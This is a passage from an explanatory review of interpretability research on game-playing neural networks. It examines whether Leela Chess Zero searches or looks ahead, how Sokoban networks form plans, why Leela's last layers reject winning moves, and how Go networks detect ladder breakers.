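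To look for search, Cruz needed positions in which Leela was undecided between two moves, each with its own clear continuation. The selection rules were strict:

- Leela had to give each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either first move, it had to give one reply at least 70%, and after that reply, one follow-up at least 70%.
- One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, three moves long and without checkmate.
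- The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares.

Cruz left out mates because Leela seems to behave differently when a mate in two is available. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 remained.

Cruz altered each position so that the first moves of both lines, A and B, stayed legal but became much less attractive to Leela, then patched one square at a time. Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely, which is unsurprising because it interferes directly with A's rival. More interestingly, patching the landing square of B's third move often did the same. Disrupting line B two moves after its start made Leela more likely to start line A. The effect was clearest in the types where L12H12 is most active.

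A search would produce this, but so would a much simpler process. A policy network's probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's probability raises the others'. Suppose Leela gives 45% to A's first move, 45% to B's and 10% to everything else. If patching lowers the raw score of B's move by 1 and changes nothing else, B's share before rescaling shrinks by a factor of e, or about 2.7. After rescaling, A has 63% and B has 23%. The log odds of A's move have risen by about 0.7, although its own raw score hasn't changed.

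The experiment measures log odds, so it cannot separate this automatic competition from a comparison made inside the network. A better measure would be the raw score of A's move before the rescaling. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) uses raw scores to study Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players, because a move's raw score does not depend on the scores of the other moves. If damage to line B changed the raw score of A's move, the two lines would be interacting before the output.

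The limited evidence suggests that Leela mostly processes different lines of play separately. When Cruz cut individual connections in the attention head L12H12, the head appeared to handle each line separately, with little information passing between them. Lin and colleagues found something similar in BT4, a newer and larger Leela network. For each of the network's top two moves, they listed the 100 internal features that most affected that move's probability. On average, the two lists had about 13 features in common, or 7% of all the distinct features across both lists. When Leela clearly preferred one move, the overlap was below 2%.

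They also removed features one at a time and measured the effect on later ones. In positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature changed later features on the same move's list by an average of 67%, but those on the other move's list by only 1.8%. Leela seems to process candidate moves in parallel and choose between them only at the output. However, the network may barely process its second choice in such positions, so they are a poor test of whether it compares moves closely.

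The two-line experiment is evidence against the idea that Leela follows only one line in each pass, since damage to the third move of the other line would then have no effect. The evidence fits look-ahead along at least two lines in parallel, which some would call a very simple search, with two candidates and a choice at the end. That name would fit only if the score of each first move reflected how well its line turns out, which the experiment did not test. The experiment is also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles in each of the four combinations of types that Cruz plots. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela already leaned noticeably towards one move.

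An informal test by Jenner and his colleagues avoids the problem of competing moves. Jenner told Filan that they had set up a few positions in which either of two first moves led to checkmate, and watched Leela's estimate of who would win. The estimate stayed high when they interfered with one of the mates, but fell sharply when they interfered with both, by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Jenner compared this to a logical "or", or to taking the maximum of two values, which is the central operation in a search.

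The estimated chance of winning is a better measure here because it is not divided among moves. But simple addition could also explain the result. Suppose each mating attack adds 4 to the log odds of winning, from a starting point of −1. With both attacks the estimate is 99.9%, with one it is 95%, and with neither it is 27%. Losing the first attack lowers the estimate by 5 percentage points and losing the second lowers it by 68, although the network is only adding. To tell whether the network takes a maximum or a sum, researchers would have to measure the effects in log odds. Jenner's team never turned the test into a full experiment, mainly because they had no easy way to find many suitable puzzles.

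Cruz also tested positions with two mates. In none of the four million Lichess puzzles did Leela's top two moves each start a mate in two of the 112 type, so Cruz composed some positions. Even in fairly simple ones, Leela sometimes chose neither mate. The head L12H12 also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other, which Cruz takes as a possible sign of a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. But a head that responded to any promising mating square would produce the same links, and if Leela were searching properly, it would have played one of the mates.

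### The case against learned search

The most direct challenge came from p.b. in a September 2024 post, a few months after the first look-ahead paper. p.b. argued that patterns spanning several moves could explain all the paper's evidence. Unlike a stock of patterns, an algorithm should work in unfamiliar positions and need far less data, because the network does not have to see many versions of each pattern.

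To tell the two apart, the post uses Leela's estimate of who will win. If the network chooses the first move of a mating attack because it has found the mate, it should also estimate a high chance of winning. If it chooses the move only because the move looks right, it may still predict a poor result.

For the test, p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composed problems differ from ordinary games, and composers try to make the solution hard to guess. After removing problems with invented rules and checking solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left. In many of these, White wins easily and the challenge is to win fast, which Leela never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten turns.

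Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half. In the post's view, four results count against calculation:

- Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas people and search engines find longer mates harder.
- When it chose the right move in a mating problem, its estimated chance of winning was about 40%, whether the mate was near or far.
- When it missed the only winning move, the estimate was still about 30%, so finding the solution made little difference.
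- If White was far enough behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero, even in problems that Leela solved.

The first result is the weakest. As the post suggests, composers of short mates have few later moves in which to be clever, so they probably choose more surprising first moves. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, the trend goes the other way. Lin and colleagues report that BT4, without tree search, solves 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. This decline is steeper than the extra chances for error in longer lines would explain. If every move in a mate in two has a 98.5% chance of being right, a network that kept up this rate would solve about 93% of mates in five. So longer mates seem to be harder for Leela when nobody has designed the first move to surprise.

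Limited look-ahead would produce this decline, but so would training on fewer examples of long patterns. Litman's results for Maia-3 don't favor either explanation. As the user raises that network's skill setting, later layers contribute more, but the size of this shift is about the same for mates in one, two and three. These results measure the change between skill levels, so they provide little information about how far the network looks ahead at any one level.

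Leela's estimates of who will win are stronger evidence against look-ahead in the composed problems. Jenner and colleagues had shown that cutting a single connection in L12H12 lowers both Leela's estimate of winning and its preference for the right move, so the two are linked in their puzzles. In the composed problems, the link seems weak. A look-ahead that ends around the seventh move could not reach a mate in eight, but it should often find a mate in two. Yet Leela's estimate of winning was no higher for the short mates.

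A composed problem also requires more than the ordinary puzzles did, because the mate has to work against every defence, and different defences often need different follow-ups. Looking along one or two lines would not prove that White wins. The low estimates are therefore stronger evidence against a broad search than against the kind of look-ahead found in puzzles with one obvious reply.

Jenner replied under the post that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often chose the right first move without computing why it worked. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. p.b. thought the same filter would have invited the objection that the puzzles had been picked because networks are bad at them.

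Jenner also conceded that it was quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and guessed that most of the network's parameters store knowledge and patterns. But he objected to the post's claim that it had ruled out a substantial role for deliberate calculation, because its tests covered only one unusual kind of problem. The post acknowledges that Leela may mix pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead.

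By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed mostly about how to describe such a mixture. In p.b.'s view, training should reach a turning point where the network discards stored knowledge because a general algorithm has replaced it, and Leela has not reached that point. Jenner saw a continuous range, from a table of the best move for every position to a brute-force search with no heuristics, and placed Leela far from both ends.

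They also discussed an experiment that would retrain Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. An algorithm for looking ahead should transfer to this task, where patterns of attack and defence should be nearly useless. They did not expect a clear answer. Jenner thought Leela would learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition than to look-ahead.

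A position examined by Lin and colleagues supports the view that look-ahead competes with cruder influences on the network's choice of move. White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives that move 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Removing White's pawn from g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate, raises the mating move to 91.7%. The researchers traced the error to features that overrate defensive concerns. BT4 solves nearly all mates in one, so the case is exceptional, but if the network chose moves by checking where each line ends, that pawn would not affect its choice.

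### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Research on networks that play Sokoban has gone much further, and it shows what strong evidence of internal planning can look like. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The networks are small research models, not superhuman engines like KataGo or Leela with its tree search. The one described below has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as Leela's network.

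The network has three layers, which run three times for every step the player takes. It keeps activations for each square of the maze and carries them from one step to the next, so it can keep working on a plan while it moves. It was trained with rewards for solving levels and was given no separate model of how the game works.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that a network plans. It must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. They trained probes to read, from each square's activations, the direction from which the player would next enter the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Combined across the whole board, the probes' outputs trace routes from boxes to targets.

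The researchers could watch these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When they made the network wait five steps before moving, its plan predicted its later moves better. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The evidence that it evaluates plans comes mostly from such examples, so that condition has the weakest support of the three.

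To test whether the plans control behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the first step of the long route to the activations where that route starts. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. The same method sent a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random changes of similar size worked in about a third of attempts or fewer. Nobody has managed the equivalent in Leela.

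In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) applied similar tests to difficult levels. Their probe for box movements could predict a push 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. They also drew a distinction that is useful for Leela between a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, and a search, which generates several whole or partial plans, evaluates them and selects the best. They found strong evidence of a plan and almost none of a search. They looked for a stored value for each plan but found none, and extra computing time did not help most on the levels where a standard search program has to examine the most positions. They had low confidence that the network does not search, since it might do so in a way they had not tested for.

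A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, traced the plan to individual parts of the network without needing probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. Many channels stand for a direction, and a high number at a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in that direction. The researchers classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also repeated the test on random groups of 37 plan channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%.

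They then read the mechanism from the network's weights:

1. One set of weights starts short pieces of route next to the boxes and targets.
2. Another set extends each piece by one square at a time, forwards or backwards, and prefers to continue straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights spread these back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for another.
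4. Where two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

To check the last step, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route fades within a few steps, but both stayed active when they removed the weights that connect the two directions. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 stabilized longer routes and let a network trained on 10-by-10 levels solve a 40-by-40 level. The main elements also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

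The later paper finds what the earlier one had looked for, several routes present at once and a mechanism that chooses between them. But the network does not seem to calculate how good each complete route is. It tends to choose the shorter one because a short route connects box and target sooner and so starts suppressing the other route earlier. A network can therefore choose sensibly between plans without assigning each a value, so Leela's good choices may not mean that it runs a textbook search.

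### What an equal account of Leela would need

Researchers can already read future moves from Leela fairly well in suitable puzzles, but there is much less evidence about what happens when they change those moves. In the Sokoban experiments, writing a different plan into the network changed how it played. In Leela, researchers have mostly removed or corrupted information and found that the right move became less likely, but other kinds of damage could also cause this. Cruz's two-line puzzles would suit a stronger test. If researchers strengthened the stored third move of line B, Leela should switch to B's first move, and an equally large change to an unrelated move should not cause that switch.

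The Sokoban researchers could also explain how plans arise from weights that work the same way in every level. Lin and colleagues trace chains of features in Leela, but each chain applies to only one move in one position. To explain Leela equally well, researchers would need to identify the weights that generate a follow-up move, those that check it against the opponent's replies and those that discard it when it fails. They would then need to predict what Leela does in positions they had not used to find those weights.

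Chess makes all this harder. A Sokoban route is a connected path on the board that no opponent interferes with, whereas a chess line alternates between two sides. Leela's representation of the opponent's moves is the part researchers understand least. Leela also has to finish the work within 15 layers and cannot continue it on the next turn.

To establish that Leela searches, researchers would still need to show that the score of a line's first move depends on how the line ends. They could take positions with two lines and change only the end of line B, so that it wins a queen in one version, wins a pawn in another and loses a rook in a third. If Leela searches, the raw score of B's first move should be highest in the first version and lowest in the third, and cutting the connections from B's later squares should remove most of the difference.

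## Leela finds a winning move and then rejects it

Most of the evidence for look-ahead in Leela comes from puzzles that its network solves. Sandmann and colleagues studied thousands of puzzles that it fails, in which an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first but the final output does not. The first version of their paper, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, mainly described how the network's preferred moves change from layer to layer. The autumn 2026 version tests why the winning move loses its top rank and how much this weakens the full engine.

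### Reading a move from every layer

Leela normally produces move probabilities only after its last layer. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers pass the activations from an intermediate layer straight to the policy head, which gives the probabilities the network would produce if it stopped at that layer. (A "logit" is a raw score before it is converted into a probability.) The technique comes from research on language models, where it shows which next word is most probable at each layer.

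It can work because each layer adds its results to the activations it receives instead of replacing them. In most modern language models, nothing else happens to this running total on its way through the network, so the output stage can read it at any point. Leela also rescales the total twice in every layer, once after the attention heads and once after a small network that processes each square separately. Each of these steps has the form

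new h = Normalize(2.34 × h + f(h))

where h is the set of activations on a square and f(h) is what the heads or the small network contribute. If researchers simply skipped the later layers, they would skip the rescaling too, and the policy head would receive numbers unlike any it met in training. Sandmann and colleagues therefore let the activations run through the later layers with f(h) set to zero. They kept the learned scale factors in each normalization and removed the constants that it adds. Keeping the constants as well changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

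In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for some language models, and that different layers may represent the same feature in different ways. They trained a small translator for each layer to make its reading match the final output as closely as possible. Doing that here would train away the disagreements between middle layers and output that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study. The lens Sandmann and colleagues used has no trained parts, but a reading from an early layer may still partly reflect a mismatch between that layer and the policy head.

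To check whether the readings play sensible chess, the researchers entered each layer's reading in a tournament as a separate player, with 400 games between each pair. The layers are numbered 0 to 14. The rating climbs from 351 before the first layer to 993 at layer 5, then rises slowly to 1117 at layer 11. Over the last three layers it jumps to 1356, 1670 and 2268. The late jump appeared again when the researchers ran the same players as bots on Lichess, although the bots played only other bots.

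The jump begins at the layer where L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Look-ahead may therefore contribute to the jump, but so may everything else those layers do. Leela also normally reorders moves late, not just in hard puzzles. In 10,000 positions from games between engines, the intermediate layers' rankings of the legal moves have little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12. In GPT-2, by contrast, the agreement between intermediate and final rankings grows almost steadily from layer to layer.

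### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one whose solution is the top move at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of them in the Lichess collection. They used a filter similar to the one in the first look-ahead study, keeping puzzles where a weak network gives the first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply a probability above 70%. Leela also had to give more than 50% to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so it can play the rest of the line and fails only on the first move.

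The network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The researchers' figures imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 it fails, or about 40%, are forgotten puzzles.

In the main example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. All the other moves lose.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
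| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

At layer 0, four captures by the queen share 98% of the probability, and three of them are blunders, so the high figure there is no sign of calculation. Layer 12 is more selective, raising the probability of the mating capture and sharply lowering that of the capture on h2. The last two layers then move most of the probability to retreats that had almost none. The network's final choice, queen to c8, leaves Black the equivalent of almost five pawns behind, according to Stockfish.

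Some cases are less stark. In another puzzle, Leela gives 36.0% to a queen sacrifice that mates in two and 36.1% to a pawn move, so it "forgets" the solution by only 0.1 percentage points. In a third, the probability of a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88% at layer 10 to 12% in the output, and the rook move that replaces it keeps the game roughly level.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the solver at some point has less material than at the start. The filter favors sacrifices, so Leela's replacement moves are more informative than this figure. The solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. This suggests a preference for safe play but doesn't establish one, because most legal moves in a typical position are quiet and random errors would also produce some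 of this pattern.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the positions that follow different moves, its value head favored the position after the solution in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, even though the network had rejected that move. Before a move is made, however, the value head gives an average winning chance of 21.6% in these puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the solution move, the average is 75.6%. In the main example, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8% after the queen captures on f1. So Leela "finds" the winning move in the sense that an intermediate layer ranks it first, but neither output shows that the puzzle position is won.

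The value head seems to estimate how the position will turn out given the moves the network is likely to play, which would explain the low estimate. The researchers averaged the value head's estimates after each legal move, weighting each by the probability that the policy network gives the move. The result was a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. The solution contributes 12.8 percentage points, more than half of the average, because it has a 16.9% chance of being played and a 75.7% chance of winning afterwards. This weakens p.b.'s argument from composed problems, which treated low estimates as a sign that Leela had not calculated the win. A low estimate may also arise because the network gives much of its probability to losing moves.

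### Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela fails

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the main look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. They had to change one rule for choosing altered positions. Jenner and colleagues had required the alteration to push the winning move's probability below 10%, but in many forgotten puzzles it is already close to that. The new rule required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. After removing puzzles where the relevant squares overlapped, they had 5,597 left for patching.

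The third move's square again matters much more than other squares. The researchers counted look-ahead as present when patching that square did more damage than 95% of the same patches on random squares, and 85.9% of the puzzles met this criterion. Bilinear probes identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Probes on a copy of the network with random parameters also do worse on forgotten puzzles, so at least part of the gap may come from the positions rather than from a weaker representation of the move.

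L12H12 works much as before. Cutting the single attention weight that links the squares of the third and first moves lowers the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of them, cutting this weight does more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together. Sandmann and colleagues also tested four of the heads that Cruz had identified in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. L12H17 and L13H3 show a similar pattern on forgotten puzzles, while the other two, both in layer 11, have no visible effect.

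In the main example, cutting the one weight in L12H12 lowers the mating capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the look-ahead still raises the winning move's probability, but other influences outweigh it. The paper's conclusion that the network computes the solution "but does not use it" is therefore slightly too strong.

It is harder to show that look-ahead made the solution the top move in the first place. In 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, the solution is still the top move at layer 13. The researchers took the 2,068 of these in which patching had revealed look-ahead and cut the same weight in L12H12. The solution was then no longer the top move at layer 13 in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights instead. Cutting the corresponding weight in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

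These are lower bounds, because the information may reach the first move's square by other routes. However, the solution often leads only narrowly at layer 13, where its median probability is 39%, so a modest loss can put another move ahead. In 26.6% of cases, cutting both weights lowered the solution's log odds by more than 1. Look-ahead is clearly necessary for a substantial minority of these intermediate solutions. In the others, it may have helped without being decisive, or a crude preference for captures and checks may have favored the right move.

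### The late shift towards safe play

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the last layers apply a learned preference for safe play. Keeping pieces and guarding the king is usually right, but in forgotten puzzles this preference outweighs the line the network has worked out.

To measure the preference, they borrowed concepts from Stockfish 8, a version of the engine from 2016. Its programmers wrote its evaluation by hand, as a sum of terms such as king safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces. For every legal move, the researchers calculated how much the move changes each term. They then averaged the changes, using the probabilities that a given layer assigns to the moves:

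preference for c = Σ π(m) × [c after m − c before m]

Here c is one of Stockfish's terms and π(m) is the layer's probability for move m. Suppose a layer gives a probability of 70% to a move that improves the king's safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn, and 30% to a move that worsens it by 10. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10, or 11 hundredths of a pawn.

The researchers applied this to 10,000 positions from engine games. Early and middle layers favor moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, these preferences weaken, while preferences for protecting one's own king and reducing the opponent's threats grow. All four preferences end at similar levels, so the final output is less aggressive than the layers before it, but not defensive overall.

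This shift happens in the same layers where playing strength rises steeply, so in ordinary positions it probably removes more bad attacks than good ones. The last layers can also promote a sacrifice. In one solved puzzle, a bishop sacrifice has less than 2% probability up to layer 5 and about 23% at layer 11, then rises to 93% in the output and displaces a simple capture.

Stockfish's terms are only a stand-in for whatever Leela represents. They describe the position one move ahead, and nobody knows whether the network has anything corresponding to "king safety". *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studied another chess transformer and found that its early layers matched human concepts well, with up to 85% accuracy, while its deeper layers matched them less closely. If Leela is similar, Stockfish's concepts may fit worst in the layers where Leela rejects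 the winning move. The measured preferences still show which moves each layer favors, but they don't explain why.

### Steering the network towards riskier moves

The shift in preferences coincides with the failures but might not cause them. To test this, the researchers tried to reduce the shift directly with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a network's activations while it runs.

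They first calculated how a tiny change in each of the 768 activations after a given layer would alter the final output's preference for a concept. Averaging these results over all 64 squares of 10,000 positions gave one direction for each concept and layer. They then changed the activations on every square by the same amount:

new h = h + α × n × v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength of the push. A negative α weakens the preference. The positions used to find the directions came from engine games, not puzzles. The researchers chose α on a random half of the 10,000 general puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 200 different splits.

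Weakening the preference for reducing the opponent's threats at layer 13 gave the best result, raising the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With α fixed at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it also solved 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose that setting.

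This is a large intervention, since the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector. Pushing the activations in 50 random directions, each at its most effective strength, gave much smaller gains, so general disruption does not explain the effect.

A more serious alternative is that steering helps by making the network more aggressive, since aggressive moves often solve puzzles. It would then solve more puzzles even if its last layers had never overridden a correct move. Consistent with this, the steered network solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to restore. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the same general set. The higher rate fits the proposed explanation that the last layers override correct moves, but forgotten puzzles may also be easier to recover because the network was closer to solving them.

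The researchers also tested whether the Stockfish concepts merely stand for captures, checks and sacrifices. They measured how well each of 31 concepts distinguishes such moves from the other candidate moves in a position. Concepts that do this well also tend to steer well, with a moderate correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety concepts steer better than this relation predicts, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the other concepts' typical deviation from it.

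The fourth concept, the safety of one's own king, is only slightly better than predicted, and it helps only in the last layers, where it reaches 90.9%. This fits the explanation poorly, because king safety is the concept most directly about safety. The network may give too much weight to the opponent's threats without having a single general preference for safe play.

Steering at the beginning of the network provides better evidence that the last layers are at fault. When the researchers pushed the activations at layer 2 towards attacking the enemy king, Leela solved 92.1% of the puzzles, nearly as many as with the best late setting. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered this way, the solution's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds arose in the final layer. The early push therefore mainly reduced the damage at the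 end of the network and did little to improve the intermediate solution. This supports the idea that the last layers override the solution, but it doesn't prove that a preference for safety is the cause, because a general bias towards attacking moves could also take effect that late.

The researchers found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of various sizes and ages, so the failure isn't specific to one training run. But they did the patching, ablation and steering on only one network. They can counteract the preference, but they haven't found the weights that produce it and can't say how the network computes it. They also can't tell whether it depends on chess or on Leela's unusual normalization. However, they cite language models in which middle layers hold a correct answer and later layers override it, for example after false examples in the prompt.

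### What training asked for, and what search repairs

Leela's policy network was trained to imitate a search, so neglecting sacrifices would be correct imitation if the search neglected them too. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether it did by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to produce the network's training data. The search made a median of 861 visits per puzzle, and on average 93.1% of them went to the solution. The solution was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

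Measured by the policy network's own training loss, the reading from layer 13 is closer to the training target than the final output is in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The last layer therefore moves the network's output away from the target in most forgotten puzzles and toward it in most solved ones.

The researchers conclude that the fault lies in the network, not the training objective. These positions most likely never arose in training, and if they had, the target would have favored the solution. But training lowers the average error over the positions that do arise, so it can reward a rule of thumb that fails in rare ones. It doesn't ensure that the network sees enough unusual positions to learn when the rule fails.

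In the full engine, tree search corrects most of the errors. The researchers compared the normal engine with a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13 but keeps the normal value head.

| Share solved, by number of visits | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten puzzles, layer-13 policy | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
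| Solved puzzles, layer-13 policy | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The researchers selected forgotten puzzles because the final output fails on them, so the 0% at one visit is true by definition and the comparison favors layer 13. Still, the table shows how much the last layer hurts the engine in these positions. With 8 visits, the layer-13 version solves almost as many forgotten puzzles as the normal engine does with 32. On solved puzzles, the normal policy has a clear advantage only at the smallest numbers of visits.

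Search can repair the error because the network usually still assigns the solution some probability (median 15.9%). The search therefore tries the move early, and the value head correctly evaluates the resulting position as good. In 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the self-play search did not make the solution its most visited move, although Stockfish analysis shows that it wins. In most of these, the value head evaluates the position after the solution as lost, so the search spends few visits there.

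## How Go networks read ladders

A chess network can favor a move for many reasons at once, so it is hard to tell what went wrong when it rejects a solution. The ladder in Go, a way of capturing stones that players learn as beginners, is a simpler test. Almost every move in a ladder is forced, so the ladder has one correct outcome, but that outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

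### A chase across the board

Suppose White has a stone on E5, and Black has stones on D5, E4 and F4. (Letters mark the columns from left to right, skipping I, and numbers mark the rows from the bottom.) The white stone has two liberties, E6 and F5, and it is Black's turn.

1. Black plays E6, which leaves F5 as the only liberty. White must extend to F5 or lose the stone, and the two white stones then have liberties at G5 and F6.
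2. Black plays G5, and White extends to F6.
3. Black plays F7, and White extends to G6. White again has two liberties, now at H6 and G7.

The position around White's newest stone is the same as after step 1, shifted one point up and one point right. On an otherwise empty board, the chase runs to the upper right corner, where Black captures the whole chain on the 55th turn. If White already has a stone on Q16, eleven rows and eleven columns from where the chase began, the chain connects to it on the 42nd turn. The chain then has three liberties, so Black can no longer threaten an immediate capture. Players call a stone like the one on Q16 a ladder breaker. A failed ladder usually leaves the attacker "disastrously overextended", in the words of Wang and colleagues, which can lose the game.

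A player can tell whether a ladder works by reading the sequence to its end, about 60 moves according to xela's *How LZ reads out ladders*. A shortcut is to follow the diagonal across the board and see what it runs into. A network that has learned either method should do equally well with long and short ladders.

### Slow learning in ELF OpenGo

DeepMind noticed that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, learned ladders only late in its training. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured this in their reimplementation of AlphaZero. They took 100 positions in which a ladder was decisive from games that an early version of their program had played on a server for Go programs, then rotated and reflected each position to get eight versions. They tested the program on these positions throughout a training run of about 20 million games.

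The rate of mistakes tended to fall while the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) stayed the same, rose after the researchers lowered the learning rate, and then fell again. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 steps per move generally helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training. Tian and colleagues conclude that it never fully mastered ladders.

In some of the early version's 20 wins over top professionals, its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped. The researchers take these drops as a sign of weaknesses such as trouble with ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at those moments but could not keep it, so the results alone would not have revealed that the program had trouble with a beginner's tactic.

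Facebook AI (2019), which developed the program, thought it probably learned ladders one length at a time and needed more training for each extra length. Tian and colleagues similarly suspect that convolutional networks memorize specific situations because nothing in their design suits them to ladders. Neither explanation is based on examining the network's internals.

Facebook AI also explains why tree search is a poor remedy. Even if each correct move has a high probability, the probability of following all of them in a long sequence is low. If the search sends 85% of its steps along the forced line at every turn and the rest to other moves, then after 50 turns fewer than one of the original 1,600 steps would remain on average, or about two of 6,400. The rare step that reaches the end has little effect on a running average made up mostly of the network's earlier guesses. The search could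 stop sooner if the network recognized the outcome many moves ahead, so the search depends heavily on what the network can judge in a single pass.

### One channel in Leela Zero

Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, looked for the part of a network that makes this judgment. The network belongs to Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that plays Go and is a different program from Leela Chess Zero. Du, then an intern at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, chose it over the stronger KataGo because its input contains only the stones on the board, the recent history and whose turn it is, so any ability it has to read ladders must come from training.

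Leela Zero's network has 47 million parameters and 40 layers, each with two convolutions. Its 256 channels each hold one number per point of the board. Du generated 50 pairs of boards with the start of a ladder and Black, the attacker, to play. The two boards in a pair differed only in whether a white stone, the breaker, stood in the ladder's path. The policy network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Leela Zero can therefore detect at least simple breakers without any tree search.

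Du then patched activations from the board with the breaker into the network's run on the board without one. An effect of 0% means the ladder move's log probability did not change, and 100% means it fell to its level on the board with the breaker.

Replacing channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. By that measure, the ladder move's typical probability falls from 39.7% to about 5.6%, even though the input board still has no breaker. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%, which would leave the probability at about 27%. The intervention on channel 118 replaces 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 layers produce.

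The signal also appears very early. Information in this network can spread at most two board points per layer, so in one of Du's examples the breaker cannot affect anything at the ladder move's location until four layers have run. By layer 4 (counting from 0), channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards. But the early layers have almost no direct effect on the output, and many later layers help turn the signal into a move. When Du used a method like the logit lens to read provisional moves from intermediate layers, the moves did not closely resemble the final output until after layer 30.

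### A breaker signal is only part of a ladder concept

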